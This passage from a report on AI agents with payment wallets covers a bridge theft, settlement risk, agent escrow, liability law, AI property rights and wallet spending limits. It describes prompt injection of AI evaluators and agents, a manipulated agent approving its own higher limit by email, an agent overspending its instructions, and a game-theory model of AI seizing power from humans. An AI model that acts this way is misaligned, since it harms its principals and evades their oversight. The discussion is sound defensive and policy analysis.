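- **March 6:** an attacker persuaded a LayerZero developer to download a malicious code repository, then stole the session keys from the developer's computer.
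- **March 30 to April 18:** the attacker used those keys to enter LayerZero's cloud systems and altered the servers that told the verifier what had happened on other blockchains. The servers kept giving correct answers to LayerZero's monitoring tools.
- **April 18, 16:30 UTC:** the attacker flooded an outside data provider with traffic, which left the verifier with only the two altered servers.
- **17:35 UTC:** the verifier confirmed a forged message, and the bridge released the tokens.

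Investigators blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group behind the Bybit theft.

The two companies disagreed about the single verifier. The day after the theft, LayerZero blamed Kelp's setup in its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), and the full report says Kelp had reduced the requirement from two verifiers to one. Kelp answered that one verifier was LayerZero's default, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026). The security firm OpenZeppelin supports part of each account, saying that one was the default but that LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two. LayerZero later conceded, as reported in The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*, that it should not have let its own verifier act alone for high-value transfers, and it no longer does so.

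The loss then spread to people who had never owned rsETH. The attacker deposited stolen tokens as collateral at Aave, a large lending protocol, and borrowed ether that other users had deposited. Russo's *Kelp DAO Loses $293M in Bridge Exploit* puts the stolen tokens at about 18% of all rsETH in circulation. Aave's programs worked as intended, but the collateral they accepted had just lost its backing.

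The size of Aave's loss depended on whether Kelp spread the shortfall over every rsETH holder or left it with holders on other blockchains, whose tokens had lost their backing. Aave calculated bad debt of $124 million to $230 million across the two cases (Russo, *Aave Models $124M to $230M in Bad Debt From Kelp Exploit*). Thompson (2026), looking back in November in *How the rsETH Bridge Exploit Tested Aave’s Solvency*, describes a threat to both depositors' solvency and their ability to withdraw ether.

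Aave and other projects organized a rescue called DeFi United. *Aave's 25,000 ETH Contribution to Restore Kelp DAO's rsETH Backing* (Miller, 2026) put the gap at about 163,183 ether, based on a higher count of missing tokens than LayerZero's. Unlock Blockchain reported that an emergency action on the Arbitrum network had frozen $71 million, and that Aave had completed the early stages of the rescue, including destroying the attacker's rsETH on Arbitrum. Kelp now requires four verifiers.

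Aave's depositors were therefore much better off than Drift's, but mainly because wealthy projects chose to contribute. An agent could have read every line of Aave's code before depositing and found no warning, because the trouble began on a laptop at a company that Aave's depositors had never dealt with.

### Paying first: the Herstatt problem

On June 26, 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that traded heavily in currencies. It was late afternoon in Germany but still morning in New York. Several banks had already paid Herstatt German marks that day and were waiting for dollars in return. Herstatt's correspondent bank in New York stopped payments from Herstatt's account, so those banks received nothing for their marks.

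Settlement risk, which bankers still call Herstatt risk, is the risk that a trading partner fails after it has been paid but before it pays in return. The survivor could then lose the full value of the trade. If the partner fails before either side pays, the survivor loses only the cost of making the trade again at a new price, which might be 2 on a trade worth 100.

Automation can increase losses when a trading partner fails. On September 15, 2008, the German state bank KfW sent Lehman Brothers more than €300 million as its side of a currency swap, although Lehman had just filed for bankruptcy. KfW had scheduled the payment and nobody stopped it. An agent that makes agreed payments on schedule would do the same unless its instructions include checking for news about the recipient first.

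Large banks responded to the underlying problem by creating CLS, which opened in 2002 and completes both payments in a currency trade or neither. It doesn't cover every currency or trade. The Bank for International Settlements estimated in 2022 that $2.2 trillion of currency trades a day still carried settlement risk.

For some trades, blockchains protect well against one party paying and the other failing to deliver. When an agent swaps USDC for ether on an automated exchange, both transfers happen in one transaction, and if either fails, the network cancels both. Two parties on different blockchains can get a similar result by locking their tokens under the same secret number. The first party has to reveal the secret to collect, which lets the second collect too. If nobody reveals it, both get their tokens back after a deadline.

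Simultaneous exchange guarantees the delivery of tokens but not their value. Someone who swapped ether for rsETH an hour after the Kelp theft received all the rsETH they had ordered, but had no guarantee of what it was worth.

### When agents buy services from each other

A blockchain can't make this kind of swap when one side of the trade is a data set or a piece of research, because it can't verify delivery. With x402, the buyer's agent normally pays before it can inspect anything. A seller could deliver first, but then the payment might fail, as about a fifth of settlements did in Srivastava and Paul's data.

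Small payments limit how much an agent can lose if a seller fails to deliver. An agent that needs 1,000 records at half a cent each can buy them one at a time, risking only half a cent on each purchase. This works poorly for a job that has value only when complete, such as a legal translation or a working program.

Escrow suits larger jobs. ERC-8183, the draft standard for escrow between agents, gives each job a client, a provider and an evaluator. The client deposits the payment in a smart contract, and the provider submits the work. The contract pays the provider if the evaluator accepts the work and refunds the client if the evaluator rejects it. The client can also claim a refund if nobody acts before a deadline.

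This prevents a seller from taking the money and disappearing, and it protects the seller from a client who never had the money. But the contract only carries out the evaluator's decision, and the evaluator may have no good way to make it.

Some work is easy to check automatically. A program can confirm that a file matches a fingerprint published in advance, or that code passes tests both sides agreed on. Research is harder to judge. Suppose an agent pays $40 for a report on a supplier's finances, and the report arrives on time, in the right format, and concludes that the supplier is safe. If the supplier goes bankrupt two months later, the report may have been careless, or it may have been a reasonable judgment that turned out wrong. An evaluator would have to redo the research to find out, and the escrow will have paid out long before then.

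The choice of evaluator raises problems too. A client who judges the work can reject it and keep a copy. A human expert would cost more than most x402 purchases. Another AI model is cheap, but the provider could plant instructions in the work to get it approved. If the same person secretly owns both the evaluator and the provider, the escrow doesn't protect the client. Escrow is therefore most useful where the parties can write down a test before the work starts.

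### Registries and the price of a new identity

An agent that can't verify quality can still ask how a seller has treated others. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) includes identity and reputation registries among the infrastructure that trade between agents needs. The best-known design is ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard with three public registries. One gives each agent an identity number and a link to a description of its services, another collects feedback from clients, and the third records checks by outside validators.

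A registry entry shows that whoever controls a certain key registered an agent, but it doesn't identify the person or company behind the key. Allen and colleagues mention that cryptocurrency lets users open accounts without registration or identification, a feature they consider relevant to AI. Someone who has cheated customers can use the same feature to return under a new name.

False reputations are also cheap. Suppose registering an identity costs 20 cents, and each purchase or review costs a tenth of a cent in network fees. A fraudster registers one seller and 50 customers, makes 1,000 purchases and leaves 1,000 good reviews. The purchase money only moves between the fraudster's own wallets, so the whole record costs about $12. ERC-8004's developers acknowledge the problem and expect anyone who reads a summary of feedback to choose which reviewers to count. This helps buyers who already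 know some trustworthy reviewers, but newcomers usually don't know any.

Even an honest history is limited evidence of how a seller will behave. If a seller makes $3 a day, cheating on one $300 order brings in as much as 100 days of honest work. ERC-8004 identities are also transferable tokens, so the owner of an identity with a good record can sell it to someone who intends to abuse it.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found in 2001 that where people can easily change names, a community has to make newcomers earn its trust, which is unfair to honest newcomers. An agent can apply this by placing very small orders with a new seller and increasing them slowly as the seller delivers. It can also require a deposit that the seller forfeits for cheating, though somebody then has to decide what counts as cheating.

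Conventional finance makes it hard to create a new identity. Gong points out that software can't just appear there as a trading partner, because someone has to open an account, pass identity checks and accept liability for it. An agent buying something whose loss would do serious harm should probably require similar accountability, and deal only with sellers whose owners have given a legal name and an address where a court could reach them.

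## Who owns the assets and who bears the loss

An AI agent can't own property, make a contract in its own name, or take part in a lawsuit or bankruptcy, because only legal persons, such as people and companies, can do these things. Hoppe's *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (2026), an analysis from the American law firm Gamma Law, explains that US law must therefore attribute everything an agent does to a person or company, including actions nobody foresaw.

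### Who owns what is in the wallet

A private key lets an agent move coins but doesn't prove ownership, because anyone with a stolen copy of the key could move them too. Ownership depends on where the money came from and what the people involved agreed.

The principal usually owns the assets. If a company gives its agent 1,000 USDC to trade with and the agent turns it into 1,200, the company owns all 1,200, as it would with any other trading program.

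Ownership is less clear when strangers send an agent money. Lobstar Wilde could not legally accept a gift, so the LOBSTAR tokens that people sent it probably belonged to Nik Pash, who ran it. Ownership of the tokens in Grok's wallet is harder to determine, because either Bankr or xAI might have claimed them.

A developer or wallet provider's terms of service can also make it the owner of customers' assets, as Celsius's did with the coins in its Earn accounts. Customers are especially exposed when a developer runs one agent for many people out of a single wallet, because they may be only the developer's creditors unless it has agreed to hold the money for them.

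According to an official analysis from the Ohio Legislature, a state bill, H.B. 469, would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to property and would attribute their assets to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating them. Those could easily be three different companies, so the rule might start a dispute over ownership. The bill was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to the legislature's website.

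If an anonymous developer releases an agent and disappears, nobody may be able to prove they own the agent's coins, even if an owner exists in theory. No one could then pass the identity checks needed to recover the coins from a bankrupt exchange.

### How an agent's deal becomes its principal's

American contract law addressed automated transactions long before AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Every state except New York has adopted it, and the law firm Proskauer notes that New York has its own statute on electronic records.

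Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about their actions or looked at the terms. Arizona Legislature's *Automated transaction contracts* adds that the ordinary law for that type of contract determines its terms. A principal therefore can't escape a bad purchase just by showing that no human approved it.

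The seller still has to connect the deal to the principal. The model law allows any kind of evidence for this, including evidence of how well a password or key was protected. Its drafters assumed that software would follow preset instructions, but their commentary left courts free to adapt the rules to more autonomous programs.

Courts could treat an AI agent as a tool or compare it to a human representative. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats programs as tools of the people who use them, which generally makes users responsible for the deals their programs make. The law on human representatives is slightly more forgiving to the person represented. According to The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, a representative's contract binds that person only if they gave the representative authority to make it (actual authority) or led the other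 side to believe they had (apparent authority).

Suppose a principal tells an agent to spend at most $500 on a laptop but leaves the wallet's limit at $5,000, and the agent buys one for $3,000. The shop saw a working payment method and didn't know about the $500 limit, so the principal probably has to pay under either approach. If the shop had seen the $500 limit, the principal could argue that the agent had no apparent authority, or that the shop had knowingly exploited a mistake. An employer could try to recover the extra $2,500 from a disobedient employee, but the principal of an AI agent has nobody comparable to sue except the agent's provider.

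In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal ordered it to pay about C$812. Since January 2026, a California law has also barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

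Mistaken trades between two programs are harder to resolve. In April 2017, after a fault at the Singapore exchange Quoine, the trading company B2C2's software sold 309 ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market price. Quoine's system had bought the ether automatically for customers whose positions it was closing. Quoine reversed the trades, and in 2020 Singapore's highest court held that the reversal broke Quoine's contract with B2C2. No person had known about the trades as they happened, so the judges considered what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the software. They found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake. That test is harder to apply to a language model, because its developer doesn't decide its prices or purchases in advance.

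### Payments nobody authorized

If a thief steals an agent's credentials and spends the money, the type of account largely determines who bears the loss under US rules:

- **Credit card:** the card issuer bears nearly all of it.
- **Consumer bank account:** the customer loses at most $50 after reporting a stolen card or password within two business days, and up to $500 after that. The customer can lose more by ignoring a bank statement for 60 days.
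- **Business bank account:** the business often bears the loss if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on.
- **Account at a cryptocurrency exchange:** the contract is the starting point, and it is unsettled whether the consumer banking rules apply. A federal judge in New York let such a claim proceed in 2023. The CFPB proposed extending the rules to digital currencies in January 2025 but withdrew the proposal that May.
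- **A key the principal controls:** the principal bears all of it, unless someone can catch the thief or freeze the tokens.

If a thief takes money from a consumer's bank account by manipulating the agent instead of stealing its password, the consumer could bear the loss, though no court has settled the question for AI agents. A transfer counts as unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer made it without permission. If the agent is the consumer's tool, the consumer made the transfer. If the agent is more like a person to whom the consumer gave the password, another rule usually makes the consumer responsible until the bank learns that the permission has ended.

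### Payments within the limits but against instructions

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, describes a family that asks an agent to plan a vacation for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that leaves out checked bags. Every merchant delivers what the agent ordered, and the total is within the budget.

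At present the family would probably bear this loss. Wagman notes that existing card protections, which OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet preserve, don't clearly cover an agent's poor judgment. Coinbase's disclaimer also leaves responsibility with the user.

The family could sue the agent's provider, but providers' standard terms often cap damages at the fees a customer has recently paid. With a $20 monthly subscription and a cap of one year's fees, the family would get at most $240. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have a contract. An EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, but excludes purely financial losses such as a wasted $5,000.

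Consumer protection law may override some of these terms, especially if a provider advertised the agent as more reliable than it was. Without a clear ruling, a family in this position would have to spend more on lawyers than it lost on the vacation.

### A custodian's failure

When a custodian fails, the principal loses whatever the bankruptcy estate can't repay. The agent's provider usually owes nothing if its software worked properly and the principal chose the custodian.

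Who bears the loss is less clear if the agent chose the custodian. A human investment adviser who moved a client's cash to a risky lender without checking it could be liable for breaking a duty of care. American regulators already apply investment-adviser rules to companies that give automated advice, so a provider whose agent recommends where to put securities might owe a similar duty. But providers of general-purpose assistants usually disclaim giving financial advice, and it is uncertain how far the rules apply to stablecoins. A principal who wants this protection should look for a provider that accepts the duty in its contract.

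### Settling liability in advance

Wagman argues for deciding who pays for an agent's bad judgment before disputes begin, and proposes three measures. An agent's permissions should record both how much it may spend and what the user wants, such as being asked before any nonrefundable purchase. A liability rule should assign each kind of loss to a particular party, for example whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. The agent's platform should owe users a duty of loyalty like a financial adviser's, because it may later earn money from merchants.

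Wagman names five parties who could bear the loss. There is an objection to each.

| Party | Reason to make it pay | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| User | Wrote the instruction and chose the agent | Can't inspect or improve the model |
| Agent's provider | Can fix an error for every user at once | Can't always know what a vague instruction meant |
| Merchant | Its own agent may have obtained worse terms for the buyer | May have delivered the order correctly without seeing the buyer's instructions |
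| Platform that ranked the options | May have favored sellers who paid it | The ranking may not have affected the choice |
| Payment provider | Could delay or refuse the payment | Usually sees the amount and recipient but not the buyer's wishes |

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 bookings go wrong and each mistake costs $300, for a total loss of $3,000. The provider could add a check that costs 50 cents per booking and prevents half the mistakes, so $500 in spending would prevent $1,500 in losses. If users instead took ten minutes to review each booking, and that time was worth $4, they would use $4,000 worth of time to prevent at most $3,000 in losses. Making the provider pay for mistakes would give it a reason to add the check. But it would also give users less reason to write clear instructions, and some might falsely claim that the agent had misunderstood them.

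Wagman's model is a rule that card networks introduced to encourage the use of chips. The side of a transaction that had not adopted the technology bore certain losses from counterfeit cards. The rule was easy to apply because anyone could tell whether a shop had a chip reader. But whether an agent misread "a hotel near the beach" is a matter of judgment, so a liability rule would probably work best for specific duties, such as asking before a nonrefundable purchase.

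Wagman also points out that the companies now writing payment standards would all prefer the loss to fall on someone else. That is a good reason for regulators to take part. Settling the rules early would also help insurers price the risk, although they would still need data on how often agents go wrong.

### Companies that hold an agent's assets

A principal can already put an agent's wallet in an ordinary limited liability company. The company owns the coins and can sue or file claims, and its owners usually risk only what they put in. People still run the company and answer for its decisions.

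Delaware is considering a type of company managed by an AI agent, called an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, an AIC could hold and sell property at the agent's direction. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, argued for it in Fortune (2026), saying it would give people a defined entity to seek damages from. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the plan.

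Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June 2, each AIC would have exactly one owner, a person or a Delaware entity, and would be legally separate from that owner. If the AIC lost its AI manager, the owner would have to run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days.

The owner would have to keep the company adequately capitalized, including by holding a minimum amount of cash or short-term securities. If the company met this standard, nobody could hold the owner liable merely because the AIC acted as the owner's agent or instrument. The protection would not cover fraud, willful violations of law, or business that the owner knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

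A custodian's failure could cost the owner more than the balance in the account. The draft excludes restricted bank balances from its definition of cash, so money frozen in a case like Synapse would probably stop counting toward the minimum. The owner would have to put in more money, and the AIC's creditors could enforce that duty. The definition doesn't mention stablecoins, so an AIC that kept everything in USDC might be below the minimum from the start.

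Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank raises a broader objection in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many companies with little money in each. Suppose one company with $1 million runs ten agents, and one of them causes a $600,000 loss. The victim can recover all of it. If the owner had instead set up ten companies with $100,000 each, the victim could recover only $100,000. Zucca adds that many such companies may use the same model, so one defect could harm all their customers, while the model's developer would bear only a small part of the cost.

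Delaware's draft would limit this during the trial, because a state committee would have to approve applicants and each test would need its own application. But outsiders could find it hard to judge the committee's work, because many records submitted to the state would be exempt from its freedom of information law (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). Quinn also reported on November 19 that nobody had introduced the bill. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor in October for documents about the plan.

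### What a trustee can do that a key cannot

In a trust, a person or company called the trustee legally owns the assets but must use them for the benefit of others. The trustee's own creditors generally can't take them. A trustee could let an AI agent place trades while keeping legal ownership of the money.

A key can only sign. A trustee can also:

- open accounts and pass identity checks;
- sue a thief, or file a claim when a custodian fails;
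- question an order, or ask a court for instructions;
- replace the agent, the custodian or the key;
- hand over to a successor, whom a court can appoint if nobody else does.

A careless trustee may have to compensate the beneficiaries personally, so a professional trustee would probably want to supervise the agent closely, and would charge fees too high for an agent that holds a few hundred dollars. The trustee also needs control of the wallet, because legal ownership is of limited use if someone else has a copy of the key.

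Under current law an AI system can't be the beneficiary of a trust. Many American states allow trusts that serve a purpose instead of a person, such as caring for a pet, and someone might set one up to keep an agent running. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted, generally limits such trusts to 21 years unless they are for charity or an animal. It is unknown whether a court would accept one for an AI agent.

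### Property rights for AI systems

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that highly capable AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. They aim to reduce the danger that such systems will try to take power from people. Their argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious.

Under current rules, an AI system is its owner's property. The owner can take whatever the system earns, break any promise to it, and delete it. A system whose goals conflict with its owner's would therefore have little to gain from cooperating.

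Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and AI systems as a game. If both sides attack, each gets a payoff of 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000.

Enforceable contracts would let an AI trade, for example by developing a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful attack. The AI would need to be able to own property, including money, because otherwise someone could take its earnings.

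The numbers are illustrative, but the conclusion depends on them. If every exchange had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last, each side could expect to earn only about 3,000 from trade, and attacking would again be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains possible even with these rights, and that the rights would not restrain an AI so powerful that it had nothing to gain from people. They would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private, and they suggest bans on buying weapons or political influence.

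Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue instead, in *The Rights Monster*, that almost any rights for AI, including the right to run companies without people, would gradually lead to people losing power. They want people to remain in control of AI systems, and they want the systems registered and their decisions readable in court. Salib and Goldstein accept that wealth could make some AI systems more dangerous. They reply that a system capable of using wealth this way would probably be a threat without it, and that trade would at least give it a reason to wait. This reply is weakest for a system that uses the delay to become too powerful to stop.

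It can also be unclear which AI owns an asset. AXRP's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) covers which AIs would get rights and how to tell one AI from another. If a provider runs 10,000 copies of a model and one of them earns $100, the money might belong to that copy or to all of them. The law would also need a rule for what happens to the money when the provider deletes the copy or replaces the model.

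Several states have rejected AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws passed in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah between 2022 and 2024, and Tennessee has since joined them. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94–2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, compared AI to a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. A Missouri bill would bar AI systems from owning property, Fox News reported. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, September 2026) describes a proposal that would also prevent people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

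The Regulatory Review criticizes these laws as premature and says they close the question permanently, which overstates their effect because a later legislature can repeal them. They also change little for today's agent wallets, because AI systems could not own the contents anyway. They mainly stop courts from recognizing AI ownership case by case. They might not prevent an AIC from owning assets, because the company would be the legal person. Ohio's bill would go further by barring AI systems from managing companies.

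An AI system with full property rights would still face the same insolvencies and thefts as any other customer of a bank or exchange. If it kept its key in a secure enclave, whoever ran the server could switch the server off, and that might be the developer whose interference the rights were meant to prevent. The AI would need a custodian that would refuse the developer's orders, and probably a trustee who could still bring a claim after a shutdown. Without them, it would have little reason to expect to keep what it earned, and Salib and Goldstein's case for cooperation depends on that expectation.

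## Limits enforced by the wallet

Liability rules determine who pays for a loss after it happens. A principal can limit the size of the loss in advance by giving the agent a wallet that blocks certain payments.

Telling the agent to spend no more than $500 a day is less reliable than setting the limit in the wallet, because the model has to interpret the instruction and then follow it. The agent could forget it after a restart, miscount what it has already spent, or believe a web page that claims the limit has gone up. Algithami notes that a language model can also respond differently to the same input. A wallet's spending rule is ordinary code that adds up the day's payments and refuses any that would take the total over $500, even if the agent believes the limit is higher.

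The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for Google's payment protocol, AP2, also assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and treats every AI model and agent in a purchase as a potential attacker. Gong calls the aim "bounded autonomy" and argues that agents become more valuable in finance as people find more actions they can safely delegate to them.

### One payment request, check by check

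Suppose a company's research agent asks its wallet to pay a supplier 120 USDC for a data set. The wallet could run six checks on the request, though real products leave some out and run them in a different order.

The wallet first checks the key behind the request. The principal can give the agent a temporary key, often called a session key, instead of the main one. The session key expires after a set time and works only within the wallet's rules. A thief who copies it has little time to use it, and the principal can cancel it without moving the money. It does not protect against someone manipulating the agent while the key is valid, and a short expiry time interrupts long jobs. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample authorizations last one hour, which is long enough to buy a pair of shoes now but not to wait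 until the price drops below $100.

The wallet then compares the amount with its caps. Circle requires a principal who sets a global limit to choose caps per payment, per day, per week and per month. A principal who sets no global limit gets a default cap of 100 USDC a month. Circle's sample settings in July 2026 were 100, 500, 2,000 and 5,000 USDC, respectively. Under those settings, the wallet would refuse to pay for the data set because the price exceeds the payment cap, even if the agent had spent nothing that day. A higher payment cap would allow the purchase, but it would also allow a fraudulent payment of the same size.

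Next, the wallet checks that the supplier's address is on a list of approved recipients. This is probably the best protection against a stranger who manipulates the agent, since the agent can't pay the stranger directly. The list doesn't help if an approved supplier charges twice or delivers nothing. It also prevents an agent from buying from a cheaper supplier it has just found. MetaMask, a widely used cryptocurrency wallet, has a less restrictive setting called Guard Mode. MetaMask's *Trading modes* explains that a payment to an address outside the list waits for the owner's approval.

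Besides making payments, a blockchain request can swap tokens or give another address permission to withdraw money later, so the wallet also checks the type of transaction. Circle lets the principal list the smart contracts an agent may use. An agent that swaps USDC usually needs the USDC contract on that list, because it has to give the exchange permission to take its tokens. But the list doesn't limit who can receive that permission, so unless the principal also restricts recipients, the agent could let anyone withdraw its USDC.

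MetaMask simulates each transaction before signing and scans it for known threats. According to its *Architecture*, MetaMask also covers losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that it had judged safe. A wallet could refuse every delegation of the kind used in the Binance theft, but that would also block legitimate transactions. MetaMask uses the same Ethereum feature to send tokens from wallets that have no ether for network fees.

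The wallet could then hold the payment for a day so that the principal can cancel it. The delay doesn't help if the principal checks the wallet only once a week. A thief could also avoid a delay on payments above $100 by requesting several of $99, so the rule works best with a daily cap and an alert. The delay would also make honest suppliers wait for their money. Neither Circle's spending policies nor MetaMask's list of guardrails includes a delay. AP2 lets a user set the earliest date for a payment, but that date applies to the whole task and doesn't hold back one suspicious purchase.

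Finally, the wallet signs the transfer. The signature prevents anyone from changing the amount or recipient afterwards, but it doesn't prove that the earlier checks happened, as the Binance theft showed. If the signing software checks the rules itself, nobody can skip the checks, but an outage in that software stops every payment.

### How much a capped wallet can lose

A cap limits the loss to the cap multiplied by the number of periods in which a thief can take funds before someone intervenes. That number can be larger than it first appears.

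Suppose a wallet has a cap of $500 per calendar day, and a thief takes control of the agent at 23:59 on Monday. The thief spends $500 at once, another $500 just after midnight, and a third $500 on Wednesday. A principal who takes 48 hours to notice can lose $1,500, including $1,000 in the first two minutes.

A rolling cap avoids this by counting spending over the previous 24 hours. After spending $500 at 23:59 on Monday, the thief could not spend more until 23:59 on Tuesday, and could take only $1,000 in total before 23:59 on Wednesday. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a limit of this kind.

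Caps over longer periods matter more when nobody is monitoring the wallet. With Circle's sample settings, the daily cap alone would allow a thief to take $15,000 over 30 days. The monthly cap reduces that to $5,000, or to $10,000 if the 30 days span two calendar months and the cap resets between them.

Spending caps add up across wallets. A company that limits each of its 20 agents to $500 a day has authorized $10,000 a day in total, and one piece of malicious text might reach all 20 agents. A wallet's balance also limits losses. If the principal keeps only $1,000 in the wallet, neither a faulty rule nor a custodian's failure can lose more than that.

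### Why caps fail

A cap is useless if the agent can raise it. Circle confirms changes with a code sent to the email address registered for the agent's session. MetaMask sends approval requests to some customers by email and to others through its phone app. An agent that can read the owner's mailbox might approve its own higher limit, so approval through the phone app is safer.

The initial setup is another weak point. MetaMask offers a looser setting called Beast Mode, which has no daily limit and no approved lists, though it still blocks transactions that look malicious. Switching to it later requires the owner's approval. When an agent sets up the wallet itself, the main safeguard MetaMask describes is an instruction for the agent to ask the user which mode to choose, and a manipulated agent could ignore it.

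The cap also has to limit the value spent, not just the number of tokens. Eco, a stablecoin company, reports that Coinbase's agent wallets have a separate allowance for each token, such as 100 USDC and no ether. That works for a stablecoin, but a cap of 100 tokens of any kind would allow an agent to spend $100 in USDC or, if ether trades at $3,000, $300,000 in ether. Circle's caps cover only USDC and its euro stablecoin, EURC, so they don't limit how much ether leaves the same wallet.

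MetaMask estimates the dollar value of everything that leaves the wallet, which covers more tokens but counts ordinary trades as spending. An agent that exchanges 10 USDC for ether and then exchanges the ether for DAI uses up $20 of its limit, though it still has about $10. An agent that trades often could reach its limit without losing anything. MetaMask can't reliably value transactions it can't simulate, and for those it advises owners to rely on their approved lists.

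A cap that counts only transfers misses permissions to withdraw, as well as delegations. If an agent gives a fraudulent contract an allowance of 10,000 USDC, the fraudster can take the money the next day without sending the wallet another request. Circle counts the full allowance toward the cap when the agent asks to grant it. But its rules don't cancel older allowances, and whoever has one can use it without going through Circle's checks. MetaMask does not yet count permissions that an owner grants with a signed message, such as those for Permit2, a contract that many exchanges use to collect tokens.

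### Mandates in Google's payment protocol

AP2 applies the same idea to shopping. It attaches the rules to the order in signed records called mandates, so the merchant and the payment companies can check them. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each begins as an open mandate containing the user's conditions and becomes a closed mandate for a specific purchase, according to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

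When the user won't be present for the purchase, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The agent drafts the conditions, such as one pair of running shoes from either of two shops for at most $200.
2. The user reads them on a screen that no AI model controls, and approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. This creates the open mandates, which also name the agent's key so that nobody else can use them.
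3. The agent finds the shoes, and the shop signs the contents of the order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates tied to that exact order.
5. The shop and the company that supplies the payment credentials compare the order with the user's conditions, using ordinary code. If everything matches, the payment goes ahead.

The conditions can include approved merchants, a total budget, a range of dates and how often the agent may repeat a purchase. A manipulated agent can still choose the worse of two approved products, but it should not be able to spend $2,000 or pay an unknown shop.

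AP2 is weaker against an agent that uses one mandate twice. The agent could order the shoes from both shops at the same moment, and each shop would see a valid mandate. The rules forbid this, but they only allow payment companies to reject the second order and don't require them to. That is an odd choice for a protocol that treats every agent as a potential attacker. A payment company could prevent double use by refusing a second payment under the same mandate until the first has failed.

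The documentation also uses inconsistent units for amounts. It defines the maximum payment in cents, so a sample mandate with a maximum of 20,000 covers a $199 purchase. But its example of the rule itself gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A program that read 20,000 as dollars would allow payments a hundred times too large.

Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. By July 28, Lumar (2026), a company that analyzes websites, had found no verified use of AP2 in a live service outside Google. The evidence for it therefore comes from its design and laboratory tests.

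### Server, smart account or enclave

A provider's server is the most convenient place to enforce limits because it can look up prices, check recipients against lists of known scams and update its rules within minutes. But the principal has to trust the provider's staff and security, and the rules cover only requests that pass through the server.

A smart account applies its rules to every transaction from the account, whoever submits it. Someone who breaks into the provider's server is still bound by the spending cap, unless they can also change the contract. But the account needs an outside price feed to enforce a dollar cap on a token such as ether, and someone could manipulate the feed. It also can't easily track what the agent spends on other blockchains, so a principal who sets a daily cap of $500 on each of five blockchains has allowed $2,500 a day in total. A coding error could also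 lock or expose the money, as happened to Parity's customers.

If a secure enclave holds both the key and the rules, the server's operator should be unable to copy the key or raise the cap. The enclave can also run more complicated checks than a smart account, without blockchain fees. Some products keep only the key in the enclave. The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents* reports that Coinbase keeps keys in enclaves, away from the agent's model. According to Eco, Coinbase's servers check the limits before the enclave signs. This protects the money from a manipulated agent, but it stops a thief inside those servers only if the enclave checks the limits again.

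A principal can keep a smart account's temporary key in an enclave. If someone extracts the key and the account holds $20,000 with a daily cap of $500, they can take up to $500 a day until the principal cancels the key. With the key to a plain address, they could take all $20,000 at once.

### What attackers needed to break an enclave

Researchers published at least eight attacks on server enclaves between September 2025 and November 2026. All required access that a stranger on the internet would not normally have.

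| Attack | Published | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Physical access to the server | Read or tampered with protected memory of an older type |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Defeated protections on newer servers |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Administrator control of the server | Ran the attacker's code inside a protected machine |
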